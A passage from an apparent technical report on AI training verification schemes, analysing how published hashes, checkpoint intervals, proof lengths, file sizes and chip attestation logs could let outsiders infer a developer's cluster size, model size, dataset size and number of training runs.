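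An observer can also infer the checkpoint interval from the left-hand column, without seeing any checkpoint commitments, but more slowly. Each gap is the recovery time plus the time spent repeating zero to 100 steps, so gaps range from about 10 minutes to about 43. As more gaps accumulate, the difference between the shortest and the longest approaches the checkpoint interval of 33 minutes. If recovery always took the same time, the difference after 60 gaps would fall short of the interval by only about 3 percent on average.

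The hashes of repeated steps may also indicate why a run restarted. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues require training to be exactly repeatable, so a step rerun after a crash should produce the same values. Unless each commitment contains a new random value, the hash should also be the same, and a different one means that something has changed. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) explains that developers restart a job when an error stops it, when it gets stuck, and when the loss, a measure of the model's mistakes, suddenly rises and doesn't recover. In the last case, according to Wan and colleagues, engineers may skip the troublesome data or adjust the settings. If the scheme allows such changes during a run, an observer who sees step numbers go back and new hashes appear could conclude that the restart was caused by a problem with training itself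 rather than a machine failure.

Engineers at ByteDance also go back a few steps on purpose after updating the code, to check that the results match exactly. This would leave a short run of repeated steps with the same hashes as before. The table lists these and other patterns, assuming a log with an entry for every step.

| Event | Timing of entries | Step numbers and hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, repeated steps published | Gap of several minutes | Numbers go back to the last checkpoint; hashes repeat unless they contain new random values |
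| Crash, only new steps published | Gap whose length varies widely | Numbers continue |
| Planned stop just after saving | Gap of fairly constant length | Numbers continue |
| Test of updated code | Short gap, often followed by faster steps | Numbers go back a few steps; hashes repeat as above |
| Change of data or settings after a rise in the loss | Gap | Numbers go back; hashes differ |
| Network congestion | Longer steps for an hour or so | Numbers continue |
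| Failure of the log or its connection | Gap, then a burst of late entries or the old rhythm | Numbers continue, or jump if entries are missing |

At the largest scale, developers have begun to avoid complete restarts. Salpekar and colleagues divided about 98,000 chips at Meta into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group goes offline and the other 11 keep training. The group later copies the current weights from a healthy one, so no old steps need repeating. In their test, training still stopped for about three minutes when they shut down a group, and one step took about two minutes when the group came back. Normal steps took 20 seconds, so an observer could easily recognise this pair of pauses. Between the pauses, steps are as fast as before, but each covers one-twelfth less data.

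Less frequent commitments make restarts harder to count. If the developer commits only to checkpoints, saved every 33 minutes, a crash appears as one unusually long interval. A second crash before the next checkpoint lengthens the same interval instead of creating another. At Llama 3's failure rate, this would happen after about one crash in six, so an observer who counted long intervals would undercount restarts.

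The random snapshots that Shavit proposes hide the step time but may not hide pauses in training. If the firmware takes no snapshots while the chips are idle, a ten-minute pause removes about 11 hashes from a log that averages one every 53 seconds. While the chips are running, the chance that any given ten minutes would contain no hashes is roughly one in 90,000.

With the network taps that Cankaya and colleagues describe, if a developer keeps its checkpoints outside the monitored area, each save would produce an outgoing burst of hashes and each complete restart would produce an incoming one. Publishing hashes at fixed times, regardless of training activity, would remove most of these clues.

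### From restarts to the number of chips

Large clusters break down more often than small ones because they have more parts that can fail. The simplest model assumes that every chip, together with its share of the servers and network, has the same chance of stopping the run in any given hour. If one interruption occurs for every *G* chip-hours of work, then *N* chips running for *H* hours should have about

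R = N × H / G

interruptions. An observer who has counted *R* restarts can turn this around:

N ≈ G × R / H

While training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (1,296 hours), which gives a *G* of 16,384 × 1,296 / 419, or about 50,700 chip-hours per interruption. If an observer counts 60 restarts in 240 hours, the estimated cluster size is 50,700 × 60 / 240, or about 12,700 chips.

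Chance alone would make this estimate uncertain. If failures are independent, a count of *R* restarts has a standard error of √*R*, or 13 percent for 60 restarts. The 95 percent range is about 9,700 to 16,300 chips. Smaller clusters are harder to measure because they fail less often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) followed 504 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips for 55 days. At Llama 3's rate, such a cluster would have about 13 interruptions in that time, giving a standard error of 28 percent.

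The total work in a run, *N* × *H*, equals *G* × *R*, so the observer can estimate it from the number of restarts alone. A run with 300 restarts would have used about 15 million chip-hours. That would cost $30 million at two dollars per chip-hour, the price that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use for proving costs.

The observer has to count the same kind of event used to calculate *G*. Besides the 419 unexpected interruptions, Meta had 47 planned ones for maintenance or changes to settings and data. Wan and colleagues cite Meta for a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but this figure matches all 466 interruptions. The unexpected ones came 3.1 hours apart on average, and only about 78 percent of those had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Including all 466 lowers *G* to 45,600 and the estimate in the example to 11,400 chips.

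### Testing the estimate on other clusters

A better test is to apply Llama 3's rate to clusters whose size is known. Meta has since reported 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a later run on about 32,000 chips. Converting that per-server rate assumes eight chips per server. Meta also expects a failure every 18 minutes when training on 100,000 chips. Wan and colleagues list 175 incidents in a three-month run of a conventional model at ByteDance and 125 in a one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model, both on 9,600 chips.

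For smaller jobs, Wan and colleagues describe 28 runs, each following a restart, in ten days on a 1,000-chip cluster. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, mentions hardware problems almost every week on 480 chips.

| Training job | Real number of chips | Interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption | Size estimated from Llama 3's rate |
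|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, later run | 32,000 | 9.2 a day | 83,500 | 19,400 |
| Meta, largest scale | 100,000 | 1 every 18 minutes | 30,000 | 169,000 |
| ByteDance, conventional model | 9,600 | 175 in 90 days | 118,500 | 4,100 |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 | 125 in 30 days | 55,300 | 8,800 |
| ByteDance, smaller job | 1,000 | 28 in 10 days | 8,600 | 5,900 |
| Meta, smaller job | 1,024 | 1 every 7.9 hours | 8,100 | 6,400 |
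| *LLM360 K2* | 480 | About 1 a week | 80,600 | 300 |

For the four large jobs, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.1 to 2.3. It makes two of the small jobs look about six times as large as they were. One reason, at least for the 1,000-chip job at ByteDance, is that many restarts happened because engineers were still adjusting the algorithm and the code, not because of faults. A developer experimenting on a small cluster could therefore look as if it had started a fairly large run.

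The five large jobs, including Llama 3, have a geometric mean of about 61,000 chip-hours per interruption, and they typically differ from it by a factor of 1.7. With this average, the 60 restarts in the earlier example suggest about 15,200 chips, and the plausible range widens to between 8,900 and 26,000. The range could well be wider still, since it is based on only five jobs at two companies. Watching for longer would barely narrow it, because ten times as many restarts would cut the statistical error from 13 to 4 percent but would not reduce the uncertainty about the failure rate.

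The assumption that every chip adds the same risk may also be wrong. Meta's figures imply almost three times as many failures per chip at 100,000 chips as at 32,000. An observer who applied the 32,000-chip rate to the larger cluster would see a failure every 18 minutes and infer that it had 278,000 chips. The extra failures may come partly from the network that joins chips in several buildings, but the paper's figures don't show whether they do. *From Detection to Recovery* cites another estimate for 100,000 chips, a failure about every 30 minutes. That is one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, almost exactly Llama 3's rate.

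Failure rates also change as operators gain experience. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says that the team reduced its daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by fixing recurring problems and keeping unreliable machines out of large jobs. An observer who had calibrated the formula during the early months would later have concluded that the cluster had shrunk to a twentieth of its size. ByteDance's runs, by contrast, became less stable in their later stages, when engineers introduced new code for long passages and the hardware had been running for months.

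Knowing the developer is of limited help, because Meta's large jobs alone range from 30,000 to 83,500 chip-hours per interruption. Comparing two periods of the same run is more reliable. If the observer counts 60 restarts in one ten-day period and 120 in the next, the ratio between the counts is 2, with a statistical error of about 16 percent. A doubled cluster size is then a reasonable explanation, especially if the step time changed on the same day.

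Planned stops are a smaller problem. They made up 10 percent of all interruptions for Llama 3, and 11 and 25 percent in ByteDance's two large runs. An observer can exclude some of them by looking for pauses after which no work was repeated. ByteDance makes this harder by holding less urgent code updates until the next failure, waiting up to 24 hours by default. The update and the crash then share one restart, but this brings the restart count closer to the number of faults.

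Spare machines hardly affect the number of interruptions, since a failure still interrupts training before a replacement takes over. They also add little to the cluster's size. K2 had four spare servers for 60 in use, while ByteDance's method calls for four spares in a job with 1,024 machines. But they shorten the gaps. In ByteDance's tests, requeuing a whole job after a code update took 454 seconds on 2,048 chips and 768 seconds on 16,384. Updating the code in place took 46 and 65 seconds.

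These times suggest that an observer could also estimate cluster size from the length of the gaps. With the slower restart method, each doubling of the cluster added about 105 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues found a similar trend at Meta, where setting up connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The observer would have to use the shortest gaps, because the others include time spent repeating work and finding the fault. The observer would also need to know which restart method the developer uses, because the method affects the gap far more than cluster size does. At 16,384 chips, the choice of method changes the gap by a factor of about 12, while an eightfold increase in chips changes it by a factor of 1.7 at most.

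Some reported failure rates don't help here. *Mycroft* (2025) cites a failure every 45 minutes at Microsoft. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, this would mean 67,600 chips, but a rate for a whole cluster may cover many separate jobs, in which case most failures would not interrupt any given job. If every chip signs its own attestation reports, an observer who can see the signing keys can count the keys instead.

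### The checkpoint interval as a clue

Counting 60 restarts took ten days in the example. If checkpoint saves are visible, an observer could learn the interval between them in only an hour or two. This interval may reveal something about the cluster, because developers of large runs have a reason to save more often. John Young published the standard rule for choosing the interval in 1974, and John Daly refined it in 2006.

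The rule balances two kinds of waste. Suppose each save stops training for *δ* seconds, the developer saves every *τ* seconds, and failures are *M* seconds apart on average. Saving then takes up a share *δ*/*τ* of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which adds a share *τ*/(2*M*). The total waste is therefore

W = δ/τ + τ/(2M)

This is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

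τ = √(2δM)

For Llama 3, *M* was 3.1 hours, or about 11,100 seconds. If a save takes 30 seconds, the best interval is √(2 × 30 × 11,100) seconds, or about 14 minutes, and the two kinds of waste together take up about 7 percent of the time. This example only illustrates the rule, since Meta may not have used this interval or needed 30 seconds for a save.

An observer who sees a checkpoint every 14 minutes can reverse the calculation. The rule gives *M* = *τ*²/(2*δ*), and the failure model gives *N* = *G*/*M*, so

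N = 2δG / τ²

With *G* in chip-seconds, this necessarily returns the correct 16,384 chips. But errors in the inputs have large effects. The interval is squared, so if the developer saves every 20 minutes instead of every 14, the estimate falls to about 7,600 chips. The estimate is also proportional to *δ*, which the observer usually has to guess; guesses of 10 and 60 seconds would give 5,500 and 32,800 chips. Any error in *G* adds to the uncertainty.

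Developers also have little reason to follow the rule closely. Saving half as often as it recommends increases the total waste by only a quarter, from about 7 percent to 9 percent in the Llama 3 example, but reduces the observer's estimate to a quarter of the cluster's true size. According to Wan and colleagues, common intervals are 30 minutes and 100 training steps, which look more like convenient round numbers than calculated values. If a save takes 30 seconds, an observer would infer about 3,400 chips from a 30-minute interval, whatever the real size of the cluster. K2's developers saved often for a different reason, which was to keep 360 checkpoints of the model.

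Modern ways of saving make the estimate worse still. In ByteDance's tests, a standard method stopped training for 7 to 13 seconds per save. The company's own system copies the data in the background while the chips keep working, and stops training for only 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. These interruptions are so short that the developer can save at every step on a cluster of any size. If an observer saw saves 20 seconds apart and still assumed each took 30 seconds, the formula would give 27 million chips. The scheme proposed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have a similar effect, because it requires the developer to store the weights at every step for verification.

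Meta's largest setup departs from the rule in the other direction, saving less often than the rule predicts. It writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, even though it expects a failure every 18 minutes. This works because a failed group gets the current weights from a healthy one and needs the stored checkpoint only if the whole system has to restart. With Llama 3's failure rate and a 30-second save, the formula would give an estimate of 2,700 chips for Meta's cluster, which has about 98,000.

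An observer who can see restarts can measure *M* directly and doesn't need this method. It might instead use the rule to find *δ*, the time a save takes, which depends partly on model size. For Meta's setup, *δ* = *τ*²/(2*M*) gives 31 minutes. Training would then stop for 31 minutes out of every 33 to save a checkpoint, which the steady stream of 20-second steps in the log would rule out.

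## Inferring model size and the number of projects from counts and sizes

The entries for one training step can reveal the shape of a model even when each entry is only a 32-byte hash. Anyone who knows the scheme knows what each entry stands for, and so can sometimes count the layers by counting roots. File lengths give the number of weights, proof lengths give the rough size of the dataset, and a whole log can show how many models the developer is training at once.

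Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept part of this leak because, they argue, the rules their scheme would enforce already make developers disclose the number of layers and the approximate scale. But those disclosures go to a regulator, whereas competitors can also read the scheme's public ledger.

### Layers from the number of roots

If the developer publishes every root separately, the calculation is a single division:

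layers = roots per step / roots per layer = 756 / 6 = 126

To infer the number of layers from the number of roots per step, the observer needs to know how many roots each layer produces. In the worked example in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' appendix, the developer also publishes a gradient root for each layer and one root for the updated weights, so a 126-layer model would produce 7 × 126 + 1 = 883 roots per step. Dividing by six would give 147.2 layers, and the observer could tell from the fraction that six was wrong. The list of tensors to commit is part of the private training specification, so a developer could also choose a different number per layer without announcing it.

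Parallel copies of the model make the number of layers harder to infer. The 756 roots cover one microbatch, a 2,048-token piece of the batch. Large clusters run many copies of a model at once, each on its own share of the batch. If 128 copies each published their roots, a step would produce 96,768 roots. Dividing by six gives 16,128, which could mean 126 layers and 128 copies, 63 layers and 256 copies, or 252 layers and 64 copies. The observer would need another clue, such as the number of chips, to choose between them.

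The count can also go wrong when the developer splits the model within layers. In tensor parallelism, a common arrangement, eight chips in a server each hold a slice of every layer. If each chip hashed its own slice, the step would have 6,048 roots and the model would seem to have 1,008 layers. The extra routing root of a mixture-of-experts model would bring the usual total to 757. Because 757 isn't divisible by six, an observer might suspect the design, but couldn't tell how many experts the model has.

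Publishing a single root per step removes the count from the ledger, but network traffic may still reveal it. To detect a developer who trains a deeper model than it declared, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely on the traffic between machines growing with the number of layers. Anyone who measures that traffic could use the same relationship to estimate the depth of an honest developer's model.

### Weights from file sizes

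Depth is a poor guide to the number of weights because width matters more. With the dimensions that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list for Llama 3.1, each layer has about 3.2 billion weights, so 126 layers have 402 billion. Most weights are in tables whose two sides both grow with the model's width, so a 126-layer model half as wide throughout would have only about 100 billion weights.

The length of a saved file gives a much more precise estimate of model size. Encryption usually adds only a few bytes, so an encrypted 810-gigabyte checkpoint is still about 810 gigabytes long. At two bytes per weight, that means 405 billion weights. A supplier who knows that the developer set aside 81 terabytes to store the weights from 100 steps could reach the same figure, as could someone who measures the traffic when a challenged checkpoint moves to the evaluation environment.

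The observer has to know what the file contains. Shavit notes that a checkpoint should include the optimizer state if the developer trains with Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, usually at four bytes each, and many developers also keep a more precise four-byte copy of each weight. The table shows how much this changes the result, using sizes calculated from byte counts that are common in practice.

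| Contents of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | File size for 405 billion weights | Weights implied by a 4.86-terabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 810 gigabytes | 2,430 billion |
| 16-bit weights and Adam's averages | 10 | 4.05 terabytes | 486 billion |
| 32-bit weights and Adam's averages | 12 | 4.86 terabytes | 405 billion |
| Both copies of the weights and Adam's averages | 14 | 5.67 terabytes | 347 billion |

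A single 4.86-terabyte file could thus belong to models that differ in size by a factor of seven. A second file would usually be enough to determine the model's size. If the developer also saves 810-gigabyte files, the ratio between the two file sizes is six, which fits 12 bytes per weight in the larger file and two in the smaller.

Shards are harder to interpret because many chips may hold copies of the same one. If 16,384 chips each save a shard of 6.3 gigabytes, the total is about 104 terabytes, or 52 trillion weights. But the model might consist of only 128 different shards, each copied on 128 chips, which would make it about 810 gigabytes. The hashes may not reveal the copies, because chips that take snapshots at different moments record different weights. Shavit also points out that a verifier can't tell from one shard how many others exist.

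Researchers have tested this kind of inference on much smaller models. In federated learning, phones or other devices each train a copy of a model on their own data and send encrypted updates to a server. In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) intercepted the scheduling messages that a 5G base station broadcasts without encryption, which give the size and time of each transmission but not its contents. When a device sends 32-bit numbers, an update takes up about four bytes per weight, so its size indicates roughly how large the model is.

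Shuvo and colleagues tried to identify which of three broad families a model belonged to. Size alone was not enough when models from different families had similar numbers of weights, so they also used the timing of the traffic, which surges when the model arrives, nearly stops while the device trains, and surges again when the update leaves. The pause lasts longer for some designs than for others of the same size. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 would mean no false identifications and no missed ones. *FLARE* (2025) reports a score above 0.98 for a similar attack on encrypted Wi-Fi traffic, falling to at most 0.91 when the traffic could also come from sources outside the training set. The experiments confirm that sizes and pauses remain visible enough despite encryption to identify a model's type, although frontier training looks very different from three devices on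 a test network.

### Dataset size from proofs and running totals

A Merkle proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, so its length limits how many items the tree can hold. With *k* hashes in a proof and *n* items in the tree,

2ᵏ⁻¹ < n ≤ 2ᵏ

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses proofs of this kind to show that a document belongs to a committed dataset. Its tree duplicates the last node of any level with an odd number of nodes, so every proof has the same length, and an observer needs only one proof to learn that length.

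Suppose a developer cuts 15.6 trillion tokens of text into sequences of 8,192 tokens and makes each sequence one item. This gives 1.9 billion items, so a proof has 31 hashes. The observer learns from the proof that the tree holds between 1.07 and 2.15 billion items, or between 8.8 and 17.6 trillion tokens at 8,192 tokens per item. If the items are whole documents of unknown length, the observer can infer much less about the number of tokens from the same proof.

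Trees over a model's tensors have the same weakness. In Llama 3.1, the input to a layer contains 2,048 × 16,384 = 2²⁵ values for each microbatch, so a proof for one value has 25 hashes. The query tensor is the same size, but the key tensor has only 2²¹ values, so its proofs have 21 hashes. The difference of four shows that the query tensor is about 16 times as large, from which a specialist could guess that the model shares each set of keys among 16 sets of queries. Doubling either the number of tokens in a microbatch or the model's width would lengthen all these proofs by one hash, so a change of batch size could look like a change of model.

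Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this leak. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, the Merkle paths are private inputs to a larger proof, and the verifier receives only that proof, whose length is about the same for any model. But the genesis proof probably reveals the dataset's exact size to the verifier, because the verifier can't pick items uniformly at random without knowing how many there are.

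Some schemes record a value for every item. In Shavit's, the developer reports one hash per training data point. For the 1.9 billion sequences above, the list of hashes would be about 61 gigabytes. Encrypting the list would do little to hide the number of sequences, since anyone who sees its length can divide by 32 bytes, the size of each hash.

The number of checkpoints can also reveal how much data a model was trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) assumes that the developer saves a checkpoint each time it has trained on a fixed number of data points. If that number is one million, 1,900 checkpoints mean 1.9 billion data points. The paper's verifier sees the data anyway, so it learns nothing new from the count, but an outsider who could count the checkpoints would.

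This calculation fails if the developer saves after a fixed number of steps but changes the batch size during training. With Llama 3's growing batches, a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would cover 4 billion tokens at the start and 16 billion later, and an observer who used the first figure throughout would miss most of the data. In *OVIG*, the model's owner publishes both the batch size and the number of steps, so the observer can multiply them to get the number of examples processed.

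The most revealing number may be the public running total of computation in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' step proofs. Training a conventional model takes about six operations per weight for each token, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *C* is the total number of operations, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens. An observer who knows any two of these can calculate the third. Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Dividing by 6 × 15.6 trillion gives 406 billion weights, within 1 percent of the true number. The result is much sharper than the "approximate scale" that the paper expects outsiders to learn, though it depends on knowing the token count well. With only the range from a 31-hash proof, the answer would be anywhere from 360 to 720 billion.

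The formula fails for mixture-of-experts models, because each token uses only some of the weights. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion for each token. An observer would infer 32 billion weights from its computation but a trillion from its files, which would total 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. With only one of these figures, the observer would misjudge either the model's size or the computation it used. With both, the observer would probably recognise a mixture-of-experts model from the gap between them.

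### Counting the runs in a log

In many schemes, the number of projects is visible. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, each run has its own opening commitment and signed ending, so if a ledger shows 14 openings and 9 endings from one developer, at most five runs are still going. Separate log names or signing keys for each project would also reveal the number of projects, and a name such as "video-model-3" would indicate the kind of model too.

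The number of transcripts reflects how much a developer experiments as well as how many large models it trains. Shavit requires a transcript for every run that leaves a snapshot on an inspected chip, because the verifier can't tell from a shard alone whether the run was large or small.

Putting all the runs in one log, under one key, hides less than it seems to. Each run adds entries at its own pace, and an observer can use the pace to pull them apart. In this invented example, three runs share a log, and the only information in it is the time of each entry, to the nearest second:

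```
Seconds after noon:
3  8  15  23  35  43  60  62  63  83  89  103  105  116  123

Every 20 seconds from 3:     3  23  43  63  83  103  123
Every 27 seconds from 8:     8  35  62  89  116
Every 45 seconds from 15:    15  60  105
```

The gaps between neighbouring entries look random: 5 seconds, then 7, 8, 12, 8 and 17. To find the first run, the observer starts from the entry at 3 seconds and tries different step times. A step time of 5 seconds fits the entry at 8 but predicts one at 13, which isn't there. One of 12 seconds fits the entry at 15 but fails at 27. One of 20 seconds predicts entries at 23, 43, 63, 83, 103 and 123, and all six exist. The observer crosses these out and repeats the search from the entry at 8 seconds, where a step time of 27 seconds fits. The three remaining entries are 45 seconds apart.

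Three entries are weak evidence for the last run, but an hour of the log would have 80 entries from it, along with 180 and 133 from the other two. An observer who only counted entries would see 393 an hour and might conclude that the developer had one fast run with a step time of nine seconds.

Real step times vary a little, so the observer has to look for each entry within a short window. If the observer follows the 20-second run with a one-second window, there is about a 6 percent chance that an entry from either of the other two runs falls inside it. The observer can correct an occasional mix-up using the next few entries. With about 20 other runs at the same pace, each window would contain an average of one entry from another run, and this simple method would stop working. A statistical search over a longer record might still find some of the runs.

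Given enough time, an observer can easily separate two runs with step times of 20 and 20.1 seconds, since their entries drift past each other once every 67 minutes. If the step times are identical, the entries keep a constant distance, and the pair looks like one run that makes two records per step. The first crash would probably show that there are two runs, because one set of entries would stop while the other continued. Recording only every hundredth step would slow the observer down but not stop them from separating the runs. The two minutes of entries above would span about three and a half hours.

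The snapshots in Shavit's design are taken at random times, so an observer can't use regular intervals to tell runs apart. Merging several random streams gives another random stream. The observer would have to rely on each chip's signing key or on matching hashes of the run's settings.

Changing the keys regularly may not be enough to prevent entries from being linked. In the 5G experiment, the network gave devices new temporary identifiers from time to time, but Shuvo and colleagues matched these to physical devices using only the times of the messages. Their experiment is the closest published test of the problem. Their cell had just three training devices, so it is unclear how well the method would work with dozens of runs.

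### Branches, mergers and abandoned chains

Once an observer can tell the chains apart, their beginnings and endings give hints about the developer's research. Some clues come from matching hashes. The single opening hash in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' formula conceals whether two runs share a training specification, dataset or initial weights, but their diagram and worked example list the three hashes separately. If the developer published them that way, without random values, an observer could compare the openings of different runs:

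| What matches | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Dataset, but not specification | Trying a different model or different settings on the same data |
| Specification and initial weights, but not dataset | Comparing datasets |
| Specification and dataset, but not initial weights | Repeating a run from a new starting point |
| Initial weights of one run and later weights of another | Branching off from a checkpoint, perhaps to fine-tune it |

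Different specifications can describe the same model. A specification also covers the batch size, the chip type and how the developer spreads the work over the machines, so moving an unchanged model to a larger cluster would produce a new hash.

Rules against cheating can create further matches. A developer could try to hide a long run by reporting it as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring developers to generate initial weights from a short seed using a known random generator. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the dataset. Two runs with the same model shape and the same data would then begin with identical weights, and their first checkpoints would have identical hashes unless the commitments contained random values.

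A merger, in which one chain continues from two earlier ones, could mean that the developer averaged the weights of two models. It could also reflect a bookkeeping decision, such as combining two logs.

Many chains end early. Forty chains of 2,000 steps each, followed by one that runs for a million, look like a search for good settings and then the main run. A long chain that stops at 30 percent of its declared steps looks more like a failure, particularly if a new one with a different specification starts a few days later. But the observer can't rule out a change of priorities or a loss of computing time. A verifier would also worry that the developer may have continued training without making records.

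There can also be more chains than products. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline how their scheme might cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. If another model gives the scores, that model's training needs its own opening commitment. One finished chatbot could therefore leave three chains: one each for its initial training, the scoring model and the reinforcement learning.

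### What a count of agents' tasks would give away

In 2026, sjadler, a former OpenAI employee, raised the same question about AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) on the forum LessWrong, on a page of short posts that begins with *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*. AI companies could publish a hash of each agent's trajectory, the full record of what the agent received and did, soon after it finished. If an agent later turned out to have caused harm, the company could show that it hadn't changed the record since publishing the hash. But sjadler didn't go as far as recommending this, partly because the hashes might reveal other information.

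Another user asked what that information could be, and could think only of the number of trajectories, which the company could disguise. sjadler agreed that the company could probably disguise it and that the worry might be exaggerated, but said the number's level and trend could reveal how much AI labour the company was using. Its variation over the day and week could also reveal how closely human staff were involved, because the number would dip when they went offline.

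To illustrate sjadler's point with invented figures, suppose a company publishes 60,000 hashes an hour on weekday afternoons and 42,000 an hour at 3 a.m. The 30 percent drop suggests that staff start or supervise about 30 percent of the daytime tasks and that the rest run without them. If the drop shrinks to 10 percent within a year while the afternoon figure doubles, a competitor could infer that the company is using many more agents and letting them run unsupervised more often.

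Both conclusions could be wrong. A count of tasks measures labour only if the tasks stay about the same length. If a company's agents moved from ten-minute tasks to ten-hour ones, it would publish one-sixtieth as many hashes for the same hours of work, and its use of AI would appear to fall sharply. Long tasks that start in the afternoon and finish at night would also fill in the dip, as would employees in other time zones.

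Even so, sjadler's argument is stronger. A single count reveals little, but a public log provides one for every hour, and changes in the count can be informative even when its level is hard to interpret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which like FlashProve verifies a finished model's answers, seems to reflect a similar view. It is designed to hide from customers any global count of requests and any sequence number from which they could work it out.

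## What attestation reports and their logs reveal about a fleet of chips

An attestation report contains a permanent identifier for the chip and a list of version numbers, whereas a commitment doesn't have to show which machine made it. Anyone who collects a developer's reports can count the developer's chips instead of estimating the number from failure rates, and can often tell which chips work together.

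NVIDIA's data-centre chips produce these reports in confidential computing mode, which encrypts the data passing between a chip and the server's main processor. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the chip releases the encryption keys only after the attestation check succeeds. A machine in this mode therefore can't start work without producing at least one report.

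### From request to verdict

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an analysis of NVIDIA's system, describes the check step by step. Each chip has a secret key, which NVIDIA burns into it, and a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip. The check begins on the server, where software in a protected virtual machine collects five certificates. Two come from the chip and are unique to it, one for its identity key and one for the attestation key that signs its reports. The other three come with the driver, the program the server uses to control the chip, and lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate, on which all the others depend.

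The checking software replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It then verifies the signatures and uses an online service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

Next, the software sends the chip a fresh random value and gets back a signed report that includes it. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. It also gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the chip. The software downloads NVIDIA's published hashes for those versions and compares them with the ones in the report. If any hash doesn't match, the chip fails the check. Otherwise, the user can start using it.

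In commercial use, this check lets a customer confirm that a rented machine is what the cloud provider claims. In a verification scheme, the developer would also send the report or the result of the check to the verifier, who would probably log it.

The chip derives its attestation key partly from its firmware, so some updates will change the key. An observer can still track the chip, because its identity certificate stays the same and authenticates the new key.

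### Which fields identify what

The check produces a signed token with a few dozen fields, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists. Intel (2026), whose attestation service works with NVIDIA's, has published a sample token for two chips. Most fields only record that a step succeeded. The table shows the ones from which an observer could learn something about the fleet.

| Field | Value in Intel's sample | What an observer can identify |
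|---|---|---|
| Device identifier | A different 48-digit number for each chip | One chip |
| Expiry date of the chip's certificates | 31 December 9999 | Nothing by itself, but the chip is recognisable for life |
| Hardware model | GB100 | Product generation |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | Software version |
| VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | Firmware version |
| Fresh random value | The same for both chips | Chips checked in the same request |
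| Links to switches (optional) | Absent | Chips wired to the same switch |
| Debugging | Disabled | Test machines, if enabled |
| Warning | None | Pre-release software, in some cases |

No field gives a batch number or names the site. The closest thing to a batch number is the name of the file that holds the VBIOS's reference hashes. That name contains a board number, a product code and a board identifier, according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*. Whoever receives the report over the internet also sees the sender's IP address, which usually gives a rough location.

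Other parts of a cluster can also produce attestation reports. NVIDIA also publishes reference values for network cards, according to a page by the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the certificates of its BlueField-3 network processors contain hashes of their firmware and hardware configuration. A log with all these reports would show how many network cards and switches a developer has, and a specialist could guess the layout of the cluster's network from their proportions.

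### Reading a log of reports

An observer who sees reports from only some of the chips can still estimate the size of the fleet with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose a log host sees reports from 2,000 randomly chosen chips in one week and 2,000 in the next, and 250 chips appear in both weeks. An eighth of the second group was also in the first, so the first group was probably about an eighth of the fleet:

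N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 2,000 × 2,000 / 250 = 16,000

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of chips seen in each week, and *m* is the number seen in both. The standard error is about 900 chips, giving a 95 percent range of roughly 14,300 to 17,700. The method depends on random samples. If the log recorded only restarts, and the same 2,000-chip cluster restarted in both weeks, all the identifiers would match and the observer would mistake that cluster for the whole fleet.

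The timing of reports reveals what the chips are doing. This invented log covers a week at a developer whose servers hold eight chips each.

| Time | Reports | Chips | Driver | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00–09:06 | 4,096 | All new to the log | Old | A new cluster starts its first job |
| Tuesday, 14:20 | 8 | All new to the log | Old | A spare server replaces a broken one |
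| Wednesday, 03:10–03:15 | 4,096 | 4,088 from Monday, 8 from Tuesday | Old | The whole job restarts |
| Thursday, 01:00–07:00 | 4,096 | Same as Wednesday, in groups of 512 | New | Maintenance, one part of the cluster at a time |
| Friday, 10:00–10:03 | 2,048 | Half of Thursday's | New | A new job on half the cluster |

Wednesday's entries confirm the guess about Tuesday and identify the eight chips that dropped out, so the observer will know if the developer repairs their server and brings it back. On Friday, the observer can't tell whether the other half of the cluster is idle or still running the old job.

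Bursts like these are unlikely to be coincidences. If a developer has 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, and each server restarts once a month at a random time, fewer than two servers would start in any six minutes on average. Monday's burst came from 512 servers, so a single job or decision by the operator almost certainly caused it.

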